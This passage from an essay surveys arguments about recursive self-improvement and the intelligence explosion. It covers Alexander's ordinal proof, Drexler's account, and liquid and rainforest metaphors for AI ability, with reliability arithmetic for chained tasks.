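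Chiang's argument has more force when nobody can tell which version is better. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and warn that self-improvement could stall or go wrong without tests that work beyond the human level and keep up with the systems they measure. In a passage quoted in The Mac Observer's *The Singularity*, Chiang also asks how far anyone can optimize a system for every situation at once, including situations it has never encountered. Developers can keep whichever copy scores best, but the score covers only the situations someone thought to test.

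Like Chollet, Chiang thinks recursive self-improvement happens at the level of civilization. People invent tools and ideas that help later people invent more. *Until Its Time Comes*, a response to Chiang, accepts this and recalls the medieval image of standing on the shoulders of giants.

Software makes it harder to distinguish an individual from a civilization. Each person has to learn calculus separately, but once a developer trains a model to do it, every copy of that model can. Genewein and colleagues note that similar AI systems can also directly share what they learn, without compressing it into speech or a textbook. Passing on knowledge could then be more like one mind remembering something than like a civilization teaching it over generations.

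### A proof that the designer comes out ahead

The mathematician Samuel Alexander goes further than Chiang. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), he proves that, under certain assumptions, a machine must be more intelligent than any machine it designs.

His measure uses *ordinals*, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2, 3 and all the rest comes ω (omega), then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, up to ω × 2, ω² and far beyond. A computer program can stand for an ordinal by printing other programs. It stands for the smallest ordinal that is larger than those of all the programs it prints:

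- A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0.
- A program that prints the program for 0 stands for 1, and a program that prints the program for 1 stands for 2.
- A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever, stands for ω.

Alexander thinks writing programs for larger and larger ordinals takes intelligence, because it means repeatedly spotting a pattern and finding a way past it. He defines a machine's level as the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which the machine knows a program. A machine that knows programs for only 0, 1 and 2 has level 3.

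Now suppose that machine A designs machine B. A knows B's code, and also knows that B is never wrong. The proof then takes four steps:

1. A can write a program, P, that prints every program that B knows to stand for an ordinal.
2. Since B is never wrong, all the programs that P prints really do stand for ordinals. A knows this, so A knows that P stands for an ordinal too.
3. P's ordinal is larger than any that B knows a program for, so it equals B's level.
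4. A knows a program for an ordinal as large as B's level, so A's own level must be higher.

For example, if B knows programs for all the finite numbers, B's level is ω. A can combine those programs into a program for ω, so A's level is at least ω + 1.

If B designs C in the same way, C's level is lower still. Although ordinals can increase forever, every decreasing sequence of them is finite, so the chain has to end. Even starting from ω, the next step down is to some finite number, such as a million, and then at most a million steps remain.

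The result seems to rule out a self-improvement loop only under demanding assumptions. Alexander's machines know every logical consequence of what they know, and they have forever to work these out, cut off from the world. His measure therefore ignores speed. The programmers of AlphaGo Zero had its code and could have worked out its moves by hand given unlimited time, but they would have lost to it in any game with a time limit.

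A also has to know that B is never wrong, at least about this kind of mathematics. Equivalently, if a successor's level is at least as high as its designer's, then the designer either doesn't know the successor's code or can't be sure that the successor is right. AI companies have the complete code of their models but can't guarantee that what the models say is true, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

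Alexander considers the objection that B might learn from the world after A builds it. He replies that at any moment B will have made only finitely many observations, and someone could tell A about all of them. This saves the theorem, but only by giving the designer everything its successor has learned. A real successor might surpass its designer because it had data the designer lacked.

Machines that work together are also an exception. If two machines each write half of a successor and keep their half secret from the other, neither knows the whole code, and the successor could exceed them both. Alexander concludes only that sufficiently advanced AI would not necessarily lead to an explosion, and his result doesn't rule one out.

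His ordinals also show that intelligence can keep rising from one machine to the next forever without surpassing a given mind. A machine at level ω could build others at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, and all of them would remain below it.

### Societies of minds

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, *Science*, 2026) argues that the usual picture of one enormous mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. It holds that earlier intelligence explosions came from new ways of combining minds, without any upgrade to individual brains. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system didn't understand what it did for the whole economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent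 than he was.

Developers train language models on what all these people wrote, so Evans and colleagues regard the models as a new form of social intelligence. They expect the next intelligence explosion to resemble the growth of a city, with billions of people working with even more AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. An agent with a hard problem can already make copies of itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results.

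Evans and colleagues also find a social pattern within single models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their thinking before they answer, and the text often reads like a debate among speakers with different views who question and correct one another. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the models did better on hard problems. The pattern also became more common when developers rewarded a model only for correct answers, although nobody had trained it to debate.

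These results suggest that argument is a good way to think. They don't show that intelligence needs many minds, because one network produces all the voices. If a single model can contain many debating voices, the contrast between a mind and a society matters less. Yudkowsky makes much the same point in his reply to Chollet, saying it hardly matters whether we call an AI one agent or a hundred if it pursues goals coherently.

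The history is better evidence, but it is about humans, who couldn't edit their own brains. They had to improve their institutions and tools instead because evolution was too slow. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems have quick and detailed access to their own design, so changes to individual systems could matter much more for AI than changes to individual brains did for humans.

A social explosion could also be very fast. Human population growth was a social process, and it accelerated for centuries. Evans and colleagues say the intelligence explosion "is already here", in reasoning models and in people's work with AI. They use the term so broadly that it no longer implies any particular speed.

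They worry that the idea of a single mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist, and they want institutions in which AI systems and people check one another. But one company could own a society of a million agents and give them all the same goal.

### Superintelligence as an organization

On Bostrom's line of minds, the human range ends with a single brilliant physicist. Genewein and colleagues instead compare AI with whole organizations. By their standard, a superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. It would have to do this on virtually any task people care about. With 20,000 experts, that means doing 200,000 years of expert work in one year.

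The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without that condition, they could build a superintelligence and ask it to solve the problem, so no AI could ever pass the test. Genewein and colleagues also consider calling an AI superintelligent once help from a large group of people makes no difference to it. They reject this definition, partly because people might keep raising their own abilities with AI for a long time.

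Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard for superintelligence than beating one physicist, but they count a collective of millions of copies as one superintelligence. They think it would be hard to deny that superintelligence had arrived if companies ran millions or billions of human-level AIs, each much faster than a person. A company might therefore reach superintelligence mainly by buying computers, with no individual AI rising above the human level.

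This assumes that the copies work well together. Human groups benefit both from working in parallel and from having members who are good at different things. Copies of one model can work in parallel, but they share its weaknesses, such as being unable to read an analog clock. Genewein and colleagues say that the copies' specialization is often superficial at present, because it comes from giving the same model different instructions, and that nobody knows how far a group of near-identical models can outperform its individual members.

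Genewein and colleagues describe recursive improvement as a combination of three processes, which they name after kinds of evolution:

- **Genetic.** AI improves the code, training methods and chips of later systems.
- **Memetic.** AI produces data, proofs and tools that later systems can reuse. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go this way, learning from its own games while its basic design stayed the same.
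- **Cooperative.** Agents specialize, which saves resources, and the savings pay for more agents and further specialization. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food.

The genetic process most closely resembles Good's machines that design machines. Civilization has improved itself through the memetic and cooperative processes, so the critics who locate intelligence in culture have described ways AI could improve too.

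### Improvement without a self

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to if tools, data and colleagues all count as part of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues answer that the word means only that the process feeds its results back into itself.

The engineer Eric Drexler had developed an account of superintelligence without a self in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler separates learning from competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for doing difficult work well. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers only competence, but people readily imagine that it would also learn superbly. In people, both abilities depend on the same brain. AI developers routinely separate them. A training process does the learning, and the company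 then releases a model whose internal settings no longer change. The released model can be extremely competent without continuing to learn from its work.

Drexler then applies this to AI research. Developing an AI involves many tasks, such as proposing designs, writing code, preparing data and testing the results, and a different system could automate each of them. Better systems would speed up the development of still better ones, so the technology would improve recursively without any system altering itself or having improvement as its own goal. Similarly, engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips.

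AI companies work more like this than like a machine rewriting its own code. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists some of their jobs that AI would have to take over. Some people work on theory, others turn it into code, and systems engineers make small prototypes run at full scale. Others look for new training data or check that models are safe. AI may soon write all the code, but it may take longer to be able to negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitized.

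Drexler's separation of learning from competence may not last. Genewein and colleagues report that researchers are working hard on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning while it is in use. Companies also use one general model for many of the jobs that Drexler assigned to separate systems. When the same model writes the code, prepares the data and grades the tests for its successor, the research system looks a little more like a self.

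Still, his account shows that progress in AI could feed on itself even if no mind ever improves itself. Chollet and Chiang make a good case against the idea of a lone program that becomes brilliant by thinking about its own code. But both accept that civilization improves itself, and AI is becoming part of how it does so, which leaves the feedback loop in place. Chollet's claim that AI will be just one more contributor may be true today, but a contributor's share of the work can grow from 1% to 99%.

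The speed of self-improvement depends greatly on whether the loop runs through a laboratory or a whole economy. A laboratory that already has chips and electricity can test a new training method and use it in its next model within months. But if the next improvement needs a new power station, even a brilliant AI has to wait until the station is built.

The threshold at which improvement sustains itself is then a property of an organization, so we can't find it by measuring a model's intelligence. With a loop gain of 2, for example, AI has to supply more than half of the research effort for improvement to sustain itself. Two laboratories with the same model could be on opposite sides of that threshold if one has enough computers for the model to do 60% of its research and the other has only enough for 40%.

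## Intelligence as a liquid spreading over a table

A laboratory can buy more computers and run more copies of a model, so the amount of AI at work can grow without any one copy getting more intelligent. This is one reason several writers compare AI to a liquid. To test the comparison, we first have to say what each part stands for.

The table is the range of tasks that take intelligence. Its surface is uneven. Each spot is a task, and its height is how hard the task is for AI, which may have little to do with how hard people find it. The liquid is AI ability. Its volume grows with computing power, data and better algorithms, and its edge separates the tasks AI can do from those it can't. Viscosity is resistance to spreading, either from one task to another or from one owner to another.

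This model predicts that AI will gain abilities in a different order than the ladder does. Bostrom's line places a mouse below the physicist Edward Witten, so an AI moving along it should learn to find its way through a cluttered room, as a mouse can, long before it does advanced mathematics. In the liquid model, mathematics may just be a lower part of the table, which the liquid reaches sooner. AI would then overtake people at different tasks in different decades, and no single date would mark its arrival at the human level. The history of AI fits the liquid model better on this point, since a computer beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, when robots could do very little that a mouse can do.

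### Moravec's landscape

The best-known version of the image comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). It describes human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The peaks are what people do best, because their ancestors needed those abilities to survive. Progress in computing is like water rising over this landscape. The water began to cover the lowlands around the middle of the twentieth century and had reached the foothills by the 1990s, and Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years.

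He based the forecast on hardware. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to match a human retina, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 100 million MIPS. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

The flood can rise unevenly. Computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but Moravec found that the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, because more and more research groups had to share tight funding. From 1990, the power available to these programs doubled every year.

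Moravec's water metaphor is closer to a ladder than it seems, because a sea has one level. A single number describes what computers can do, and they can do every task below it. This is almost the same as the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the sea level as the model's ability and the height of the land as the benchmark's difficulty. Moravec does give up the idea that people fit on the same scale, since human ability isn't at one level across tasks. A thick liquid like honey would also remove the common level for computers, because it can pile up in one place and leave nearby places dry.

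A bigger problem is knowing how high each task sits. Moravec put social interaction on a peak, yet language models could hold a fluent conversation before robots could do most housework. Perhaps he meant more than conversation. But if we learn a task's height only when AI succeeds at it, calling a task "high ground" just means that AI can't do it yet. One way to make the picture testable is to estimate the computing power a task needs, as Moravec did for vision.

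### Leaks and ooze

In Moravec's picture, ability spreads over tasks, and in Miles Brundage's *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid* (2025) it also spreads between people. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who helped write the parody about supersized machines, begins with how the amount of AI in use can change. Users can often set how long a model thinks before it answers, and pay accordingly. Companies run more copies of a model when demand is high and fewer when it is low, so the amount of AI in a data centre rises and falls like water in a bath with the tap running and the plug out. Developers can also split AI up or combine it, for example by training a small, cheap model on the answers of a large one.

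Brundage also argues that AI leaks. After OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a similar one within months, although OpenAI had published very little about how o1 worked. Ideas about algorithms spread easily, but the ability to make hardware spreads much more slowly, because making advanced chips means getting millions or billions of details right. China remains behind in chipmaking after spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Someone who stole a model would therefore still lack the computers to run it on its owner's scale.

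In *Oozy Intelligence in Slow Time*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao argues that the price of intelligence is what matters. He had boxes of cheap electronic parts that he never used because looking up the documentation was tedious. It makes no sense to spend $30 worth of intelligence learning to use a 50-cent part, but it does make sense to spend 25 cents' worth. Once ChatGPT did most of the work, Rao started playing with the parts. This took cheap intelligence and a lot of patience, not great intelligence. The liquid here is seeping into tasks that a person could always have done but that were never worth a person's time.

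A 2026 paper from the policy research institute RAND also describes intelligence "oozing" into daily life, and concludes that a widely distributed superintelligence, made up of millions of models and agents, is already here. This definition is very broad. If we count everything the members of an ecosystem can do together, then humanity was superintelligent long before computers. The paper is more convincing on policy, where it argues that rules covering only the few leading laboratories will miss most of the AI that people use.

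Liquid images can also suggest rapid change. In *Prophecies of the Flood*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI in the workplace, reports that AI researchers have begun to talk about an imminent flood of intelligence, by which they mean that very capable systems will arrive soon and change society quickly.

### From no crystal to no monopoly

Brundage draws two conclusions about policy from the comparison. His reasoning goes like this:

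1. AI ability comes in continuous amounts, and it has grown in small increments. There was no sharp point at which AI began to reason, for instance.
2. It will not suddenly crystallize into a well-defined thing called "AGI".
3. So there is no threshold that only one organization can cross.
4. If one company can build a certain kind of system, many others will be able to do so soon afterwards, or even at the same time if they spend more computing power to make up for worse algorithms.
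5. So we shouldn't expect any company or country to have a monopoly on AI, and we shouldn't wait for a milestone before taking AI seriously.

The advice about milestones is sound. If AI gets more powerful every month, a government that waits for somebody to announce AGI could wait through most of the important changes. It can still use an arbitrary threshold, as countries do when they let people vote at 18.

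The conclusion about monopoly is weaker, because step 4 doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Oil also comes in continuous amounts, yet Standard Oil came to control about nine-tenths of American refining. Ideas leaking quickly between laboratories would prevent a monopoly, even if one laboratory crossed a sharp threshold first. If every laboratory could keep its methods secret, one of them might get further and further ahead without crossing any threshold.

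Brundage acknowledges that no analogy for AI is perfect and that none can replace studying the technology. His case against monopoly rests mostly on facts about the technology, such as DeepSeek's quick imitation of o1, and would be about as strong without the liquid analogy.

### Sharp effects from a gradual rise

An AI's effects may rise unevenly even if its ability rises smoothly. Suppose, as an illustration, that a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the whole job only about 12% of the time, because 0.9 to the 20th power is about 0.12. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time.

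| Steps done correctly | 20-step jobs finished | 100-step jobs finished | Longest job finished at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 692 steps |

Suppose a firm will hand the job to AI only if it succeeds at least 80% of the time. At 98% per step, the AI finishes 67% of the jobs, so the firm keeps its staff. At 99% per step, the AI meets the threshold and the firm could replace them. The staff would experience this as a sudden change, though the AI's success rate per step rose by only one percentage point.

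Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. If an AI gets each step right with probability p, the longest job it can finish with probability s has about

ln(s) / ln(p)

steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the job. So a test of short tasks can make progress look as if it is running out just when AI is becoming able to do much longer ones.

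The formula assumes that each step is equally likely to fail, whatever happened before, and that the AI never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task with trivial steps, looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. Most of the first models they tested did a single step almost perfectly, but even the best of that group made a mistake within 15 steps more than half the time. The models also became more likely to make mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Reasoning models didn't have this problem, and GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps.

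Newer models still do worse on long chains of steps. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a test in which models write code for working 3D scenes, scores fell as the number of steps grew. With 13 steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, so reliability over a long job also depends on the software around the model.

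We might therefore expect AI to take over jobs in order of length, with each new model suddenly succeeding at jobs that the last one nearly always failed. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) call this pattern "crashing waves" and contrast it with a "rising tide", in which success rates improve gradually on short and long jobs alike. They had experienced workers judge the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work, and counted a result as a success if it was usable without edits.

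The improvement was like a rising tide, in that newer models were better by about the same amount on tasks of every length. When a task took people ten times as long, the success rate fell by only about 7 percentage points, from 60% to about 53%. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% to more than 70%.

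METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had found a curve about four times as steep, mostly on software and research tasks. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task probably explains much of the difference. METR's tasks tend to have exact answers, while those in the Mertens study are more open-ended. A report that takes ten hours to write doesn't necessarily have ten times as many places where one mistake ruins the result as a report that takes one hour. The Mertens tasks also included all the necessary information and limited answers to 700 words, which leaves out much of what makes long projects fragile.

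So the same gradual rise in ability can look like a slow tide in an office of writers and a sudden wave in an office of programmers. The ability to do the 20-step job also seems to appear suddenly if we mark the job pass or fail, but grows gradually if we count correct steps. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that researchers still debate whether new abilities really appear suddenly or only seem to because of how people measure them.

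### Whether the leader's advantage lasts

Chained tasks also affect Brundage's argument about monopoly. Suppose a rich company and a small developer both start with an error rate of 20% per step, which halves every year for the company and every two years for the small developer. After two years, the company gets 95% of steps right and the small developer 90%, a gap of 5 percentage points. After eight years, both are close to perfect and the gap is about 1.2 points.

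But the small developer falls further behind if we compare the longest jobs that each AI finishes at least half the time. The company leads by 13 steps to 6 after two years and by 886 to 55 after eight.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. The paper compares a developer whose spending on computing grows exponentially with one whose budget is fixed, assuming that both benefit from better chips and algorithms. On any measure with a ceiling, such as a success rate, the gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing. On a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of a job, the gap lasts unless the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

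Which measure matters depends on what people want. Any cheap smartphone can beat the world chess champion, so a player who wants only a superhuman opponent gains nothing from a supercomputer. But if a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the richest developer may win every time, even when its lead is tiny. Brundage's prediction that others will catch up is therefore right for work that AI can do well enough, but doubtful where doing more or beating a rival always brings a further benefit.

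Some dangers depend on AI reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. For these dangers, Fogelson and colleagues' result is worrying, because it implies that many small developers would eventually build AI that capable too. This supports Brundage's advice to prepare society for the spread of AI, though the spread could take a long time. The gap between leading and smaller developers typically widens before it narrows, and companies can hold others back further by keeping their best methods secret.

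### Freezing, overflowing and joining up

Real liquids freeze, which is a problem for an argument against crystallization that compares intelligence to a liquid. Water cools gradually but turns solid at a particular temperature, so gradual change in one quantity doesn't rule out a sudden change in kind. Pure, still water can stay liquid well below 0°C and then freeze within seconds once a crystal forms.

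Steven Byrnes expects something like this in *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and cites the human brain as proof that such a core can exist. An AI built around it would be far more powerful than today's and need much less computing power, so it could appear suddenly and in one place. The world's data centres would be like the very cold water, with far more computing power than the new method needs.

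Hanson's *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* gives a reason to doubt this. One team can jump far ahead only if AI progress is unusually lumpy, meaning it comes in a few large discoveries. Research on innovation finds that most of the value usually comes from many small improvements. That is a good reason to think a sudden freeze is unlikely, but it is evidence about what usually happens, and Byrnes is predicting an exception. Brundage's step 2 is therefore a reasonable bet based on AI progress so far, but the comparison to a liquid adds no further support for it.

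A ridge can also hold water back until it reaches the top, spills over and fills the whole valley behind. One missing skill could hold AI back in the same way. An AI that knows a lot about accounting is little use to an accountant if it can't open the files. Learning to use a computer reliably would make it useful in thousands of jobs at once.

Separate puddles can also join. A program that writes code and another that runs it are each of limited use alone. When they are connected, the first can use the results from the second to correct its mistakes and try again. Together they can do work that neither could do alone, even if neither program improves.

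AI may not spread to every skill the way a liquid eventually fills every hollow. *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* compares two drawings of AI that differ on this. In the first, by the writer Tomas Pueyo, AI is a growing blob that gradually covers the whole circle of human skills. In the second, by the data scientist Colin Fraser, AI is a star whose points get longer while the gaps between them stay deep. If Fraser is right, further progress will mostly improve AI at what it already does well.

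*Don't treat AI's skillset as static* replies that AI has kept gaining new skills in recent years as well as improving old ones, so the simplest forecast is that it will gain more. Some gaps have closed quickly, such as Gemini's weakness on visual puzzles. That counts against picturing AI's skills as a star with permanent gaps, but it doesn't show that every gap will close.

The liquid also shares a problem with the ladder. A liquid is the same everywhere, so the image suggests that one substance produces ability in chess, nursing and law. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* attacked the idea that intelligence comes in amounts, and *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, from the same blog, complains about people who treat it as something we can pour into a vessel until it becomes our master. Brundage's version can partly avoid this objection, since thinking time, copies and computing power do come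 in amounts, though how much ability they produce at each task is a separate question.

### When the water reaches AI design

The physicist Max Tegmark adds "designing AI" to Moravec's landscape, which had no such label, in the book *Life 3.0* (2017). Hanson's review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, quotes him describing a "critical sea level" at which machines become able to design AI. Until the water reaches that level, it rises because people improve machines, and afterwards machines improving machines drive the rise.

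The liquid picture can still include the self-improvement loop if we place pumps on the table, one for each part of AI research, such as writing code, preparing data or planning experiments. Each pump starts when the liquid covers it, and adds more liquid. If ten pumps stand at different heights, the flow increases in ten steps, each of which we may hardly notice, but if they all stand at the same height, the flow jumps at once.

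Tegmark's critical level is like the second arrangement, but AI research looks more like the first because it consists of many different jobs. Some of the pumps are already running. *Iron Makes Iron* reports METR's finding that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. AI did a growing share of the work over that period. The last few pumps could still limit the flow.

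Tegmark also assumes that the new water will spread over the whole table. In the story that opens his book, a system built only to program AI redesigns itself four times in five hours and becomes superhuman at that task. After five more hours and further redesigns, it can do half the small online jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk acceptably well, and within three days it is making world-class animated films. Hanson objects that this requires a simple, general design that nobody has found, one that would let an AI first become smarter in general and then learn particular skills from little data. People mostly learn specific skills and are bad at applying them to new problems. If skill at AI research carries over poorly to other work, the pumps might fill one end of the table and leave the other nearly dry.

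A gradual rise can still be fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that people often confuse discontinuous progress with progress that is fast but continuous. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects continuous progress, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) emphasizes that he also expects it to accelerate dramatically. His view is quite different from expecting bottlenecks to keep progress slow. With enough pumps, the liquid could cover most of the table in a few years without changing in kind.

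### The thresholds that remain

The liquid picture assumes that there is no level of general intelligence at which AI turns into a different sort of thing. Anyone who accepts it should ask which tasks AI can do, how reliably and at what price, instead of when AGI will arrive. But this is an assumption, so it can't refute Byrnes, who thinks there is such a level.

The liquid model does allow thresholds in particular jobs, such as when AI becomes reliable enough for a firm to use or cheap enough to sort Rao's electronic parts. People cross these thresholds at different times in different places. They would add up to a sudden change for the whole economy only if many jobs had nearly the same threshold, or if they all needed one skill that AI lacked.

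The self-improvement loop can also have a threshold. Improvement sustains itself if the pumps add liquid fast enough to keep it flowing. That depends on the strength of the loop, which nobody can work out from the shape of the table.

Finally, the water could cover the highest peak, and AI would then outperform people at every task on the map. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not an intelligence explosion happens first. In Moravec's version, the flood reaches the peaks simply because computers keep getting faster.

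## Intelligence as niches in a rainforest

In the rainforest picture, abilities at chess, nursing and law are adaptations to different niches, whereas the liquid picture treats them as one substance. A species' niche is where it lives, what it eats and what it has to avoid. Several critics of the ladder think that asking which of two minds is more intelligent makes as little sense as asking whether an orchid is a better plant than a fern.

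### Kelly's many kinds of mind

Kevin Kelly, who described Bostrom's graph as a ladder, sets out this view in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium. Kelly makes five claims, which he calls heresies:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless.
2. Humans don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either.
3. Cost will limit how well other materials can reproduce human thought.
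4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

For the first claim, Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to an older mistake that is still common, the idea that evolution is a ladder on which fish became reptiles, then mammals, then humans, each a little more evolved than the last. The biologist David Hillis draws the tree of life as a disk, with the earliest organisms at the centre and today's species around the rim. Humans are on the rim along with cockroaches, clams, ferns and bacteria, whose ancestors have also reproduced successfully for three billion years. Kelly concludes that every living species is equally evolved.

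He then asks us to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, which nobody knows how to do. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways. The New Atlantis adds that dogs read human faces and tones of voice in ways chimpanzees can't, and crows use tools in ways dogs can't.

The animals are better evidence than the disk, because two species on the rim can have been evolving for the same length of time without being equally good at anything. Cheetahs and tortoises have been evolving for equally long, but cheetahs are faster. The disk does refute the idea that evolution was climbing towards us, so we shouldn't mistake a line from mouse to Einstein for a route that minds have to follow.

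Kelly pictures a huge space of possible minds instead of a ladder, with human minds in one corner. Engineers who wanted to fly began by studying flapping wings and ended up with propellers and fixed wings, which no animal has. Kelly thinks AI developers will similarly invent new ways of thinking. His examples include an extremely slow mind with a vast memory, and a hive of smart minds that don't know they are a hive. He therefore expects "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion", meaning a burst of new varieties like the one that produced many of the main groups of animals.

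Kelly's list of minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a yet greater one. This is recursive self-improvement, so his rainforest view allows for it. Even if there are many kinds of minds, one of them could be an AI that keeps building better AIs.

Kelly's essay objects both that the ladder misdescribes intelligence and that the self-improvement loop is weak. Discussions of this subject often conflate the two objections, but the second could be true even if intelligence were a single number. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking holds progress back. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that experiments on living cells can go no faster than the cells themselves. He also saw no sign in 2017 that AI's abilities were growing exponentially,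 though the resources going into it were. When he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil replied that AI advances one level at a time and that each level takes exponentially more computing.

Kelly admits he could be wrong. His prediction that no AI would be general-purpose already looks wrong, since a single model can now write software, translate novels and prove theorems. His prediction that no single AI would do everything better than humans has held up so far.

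### Hoel's superorganism

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks most of Kelly's claims follow from one way of looking at intelligence. In a July 2017 essay, now on The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel contrasts two frameworks. In the *deistic* one, intelligence is a single variable, with rocks at one end and a godlike AI at the other. He calls it deistic because it assumes that something like omniscience is possible. In the *evolutionary* one, intelligence means being adapted to a small part of the space of all possible problems. Different intelligences coexist, like the plants, birds and worms on the "tangled bank" at the end of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

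Hoel asks us to imagine a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to stand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal known for its hardiness), and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such a creature, but it could not exist. He thinks superintelligence is impossible for the same reason, and that no single brain or network could play perfect Go and also bluff at poker, tell a funny story, factor enormous numbers and plan world domination.

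The superorganism has to beat every specialist in its own niche, while a superintelligence, as people usually define it, only has to beat humans. A reader of Hoel's essay points out that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may be a limit beyond which every gain in one ability means a loss in another, but humans could be far from it. Similarly, machines travel much faster than people, even though the speed of light limits both.

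In a later note, Hoel says that individual AI agents now do well at many tasks and that he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

### What specialists gain

Kelly and Hoel both base their arguments on trade-offs. Kelly compares a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent version of the argument. It starts with biology, where a change that helps an organism in one niche often hurts it in another. A thick beak cracks hard seeds but is clumsy with small ones.

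Something similar can happen in a neural network, where training repeatedly adjusts internal settings to reduce errors. If two tasks use the same settings but need opposite adjustments, progress on one undoes progress on the other, which researchers call *negative transfer*. If the tasks share some structure, training on one can help with the other. Goldfeder and colleagues expect folding proteins and folding laundry to interfere with each other. An AI that does both probably won't fold proteins as well as a specialist, unless it has separate parts for the two jobs.

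Suppose, for example, that an AI's score on each task is the square root of the training effort put into that task.

| System | Total effort | Proteins | Laundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein specialist | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Laundry specialist | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Small generalist | 100 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Large generalist | 300 | 12.2 | 12.2 |

With equal effort, the specialists beat the small generalist, but the large generalist beats both specialists at their own tasks. A protein specialist with an effort of 300 would score 17.3 and win again, so the best system at any one task is still a specialist, if somebody is willing to put that much effort into it. How much a system loses by being general also depends on how much the tasks have in common. If each unit of effort on one task were worth half a unit on the other, the small generalist would score 8.7 on both. If it were worth a full unit, the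 small generalist would score 10 on both and there would be no trade-off.

Kelly is right that nobody can optimize everything at once. But that tradeoff is about how to divide a given budget, and AI budgets have grown enormously. We can't infer from it whether a big general system will beat existing specialists, including human ones.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hoel and Goldfeder both cite a mathematical result in support of specialization. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider programs that search for something. There is a finite number of places to look, and each place has one of a finite number of values. A *problem*, f, is any way of assigning values to places. A search algorithm chooses where to look next on the basis of what it has found so far, and it never looks in the same place twice. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number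 of looks m, and any sequence of values d that they might find,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where P is the probability of finding that sequence and each sum runs over every possible problem f. If we give all problems equal weight, every algorithm is therefore equally likely to find any particular sequence of values. Any measure of success that depends only on the values found has the same average for all of them. An algorithm that does better than random search on some problems must do worse on the rest.

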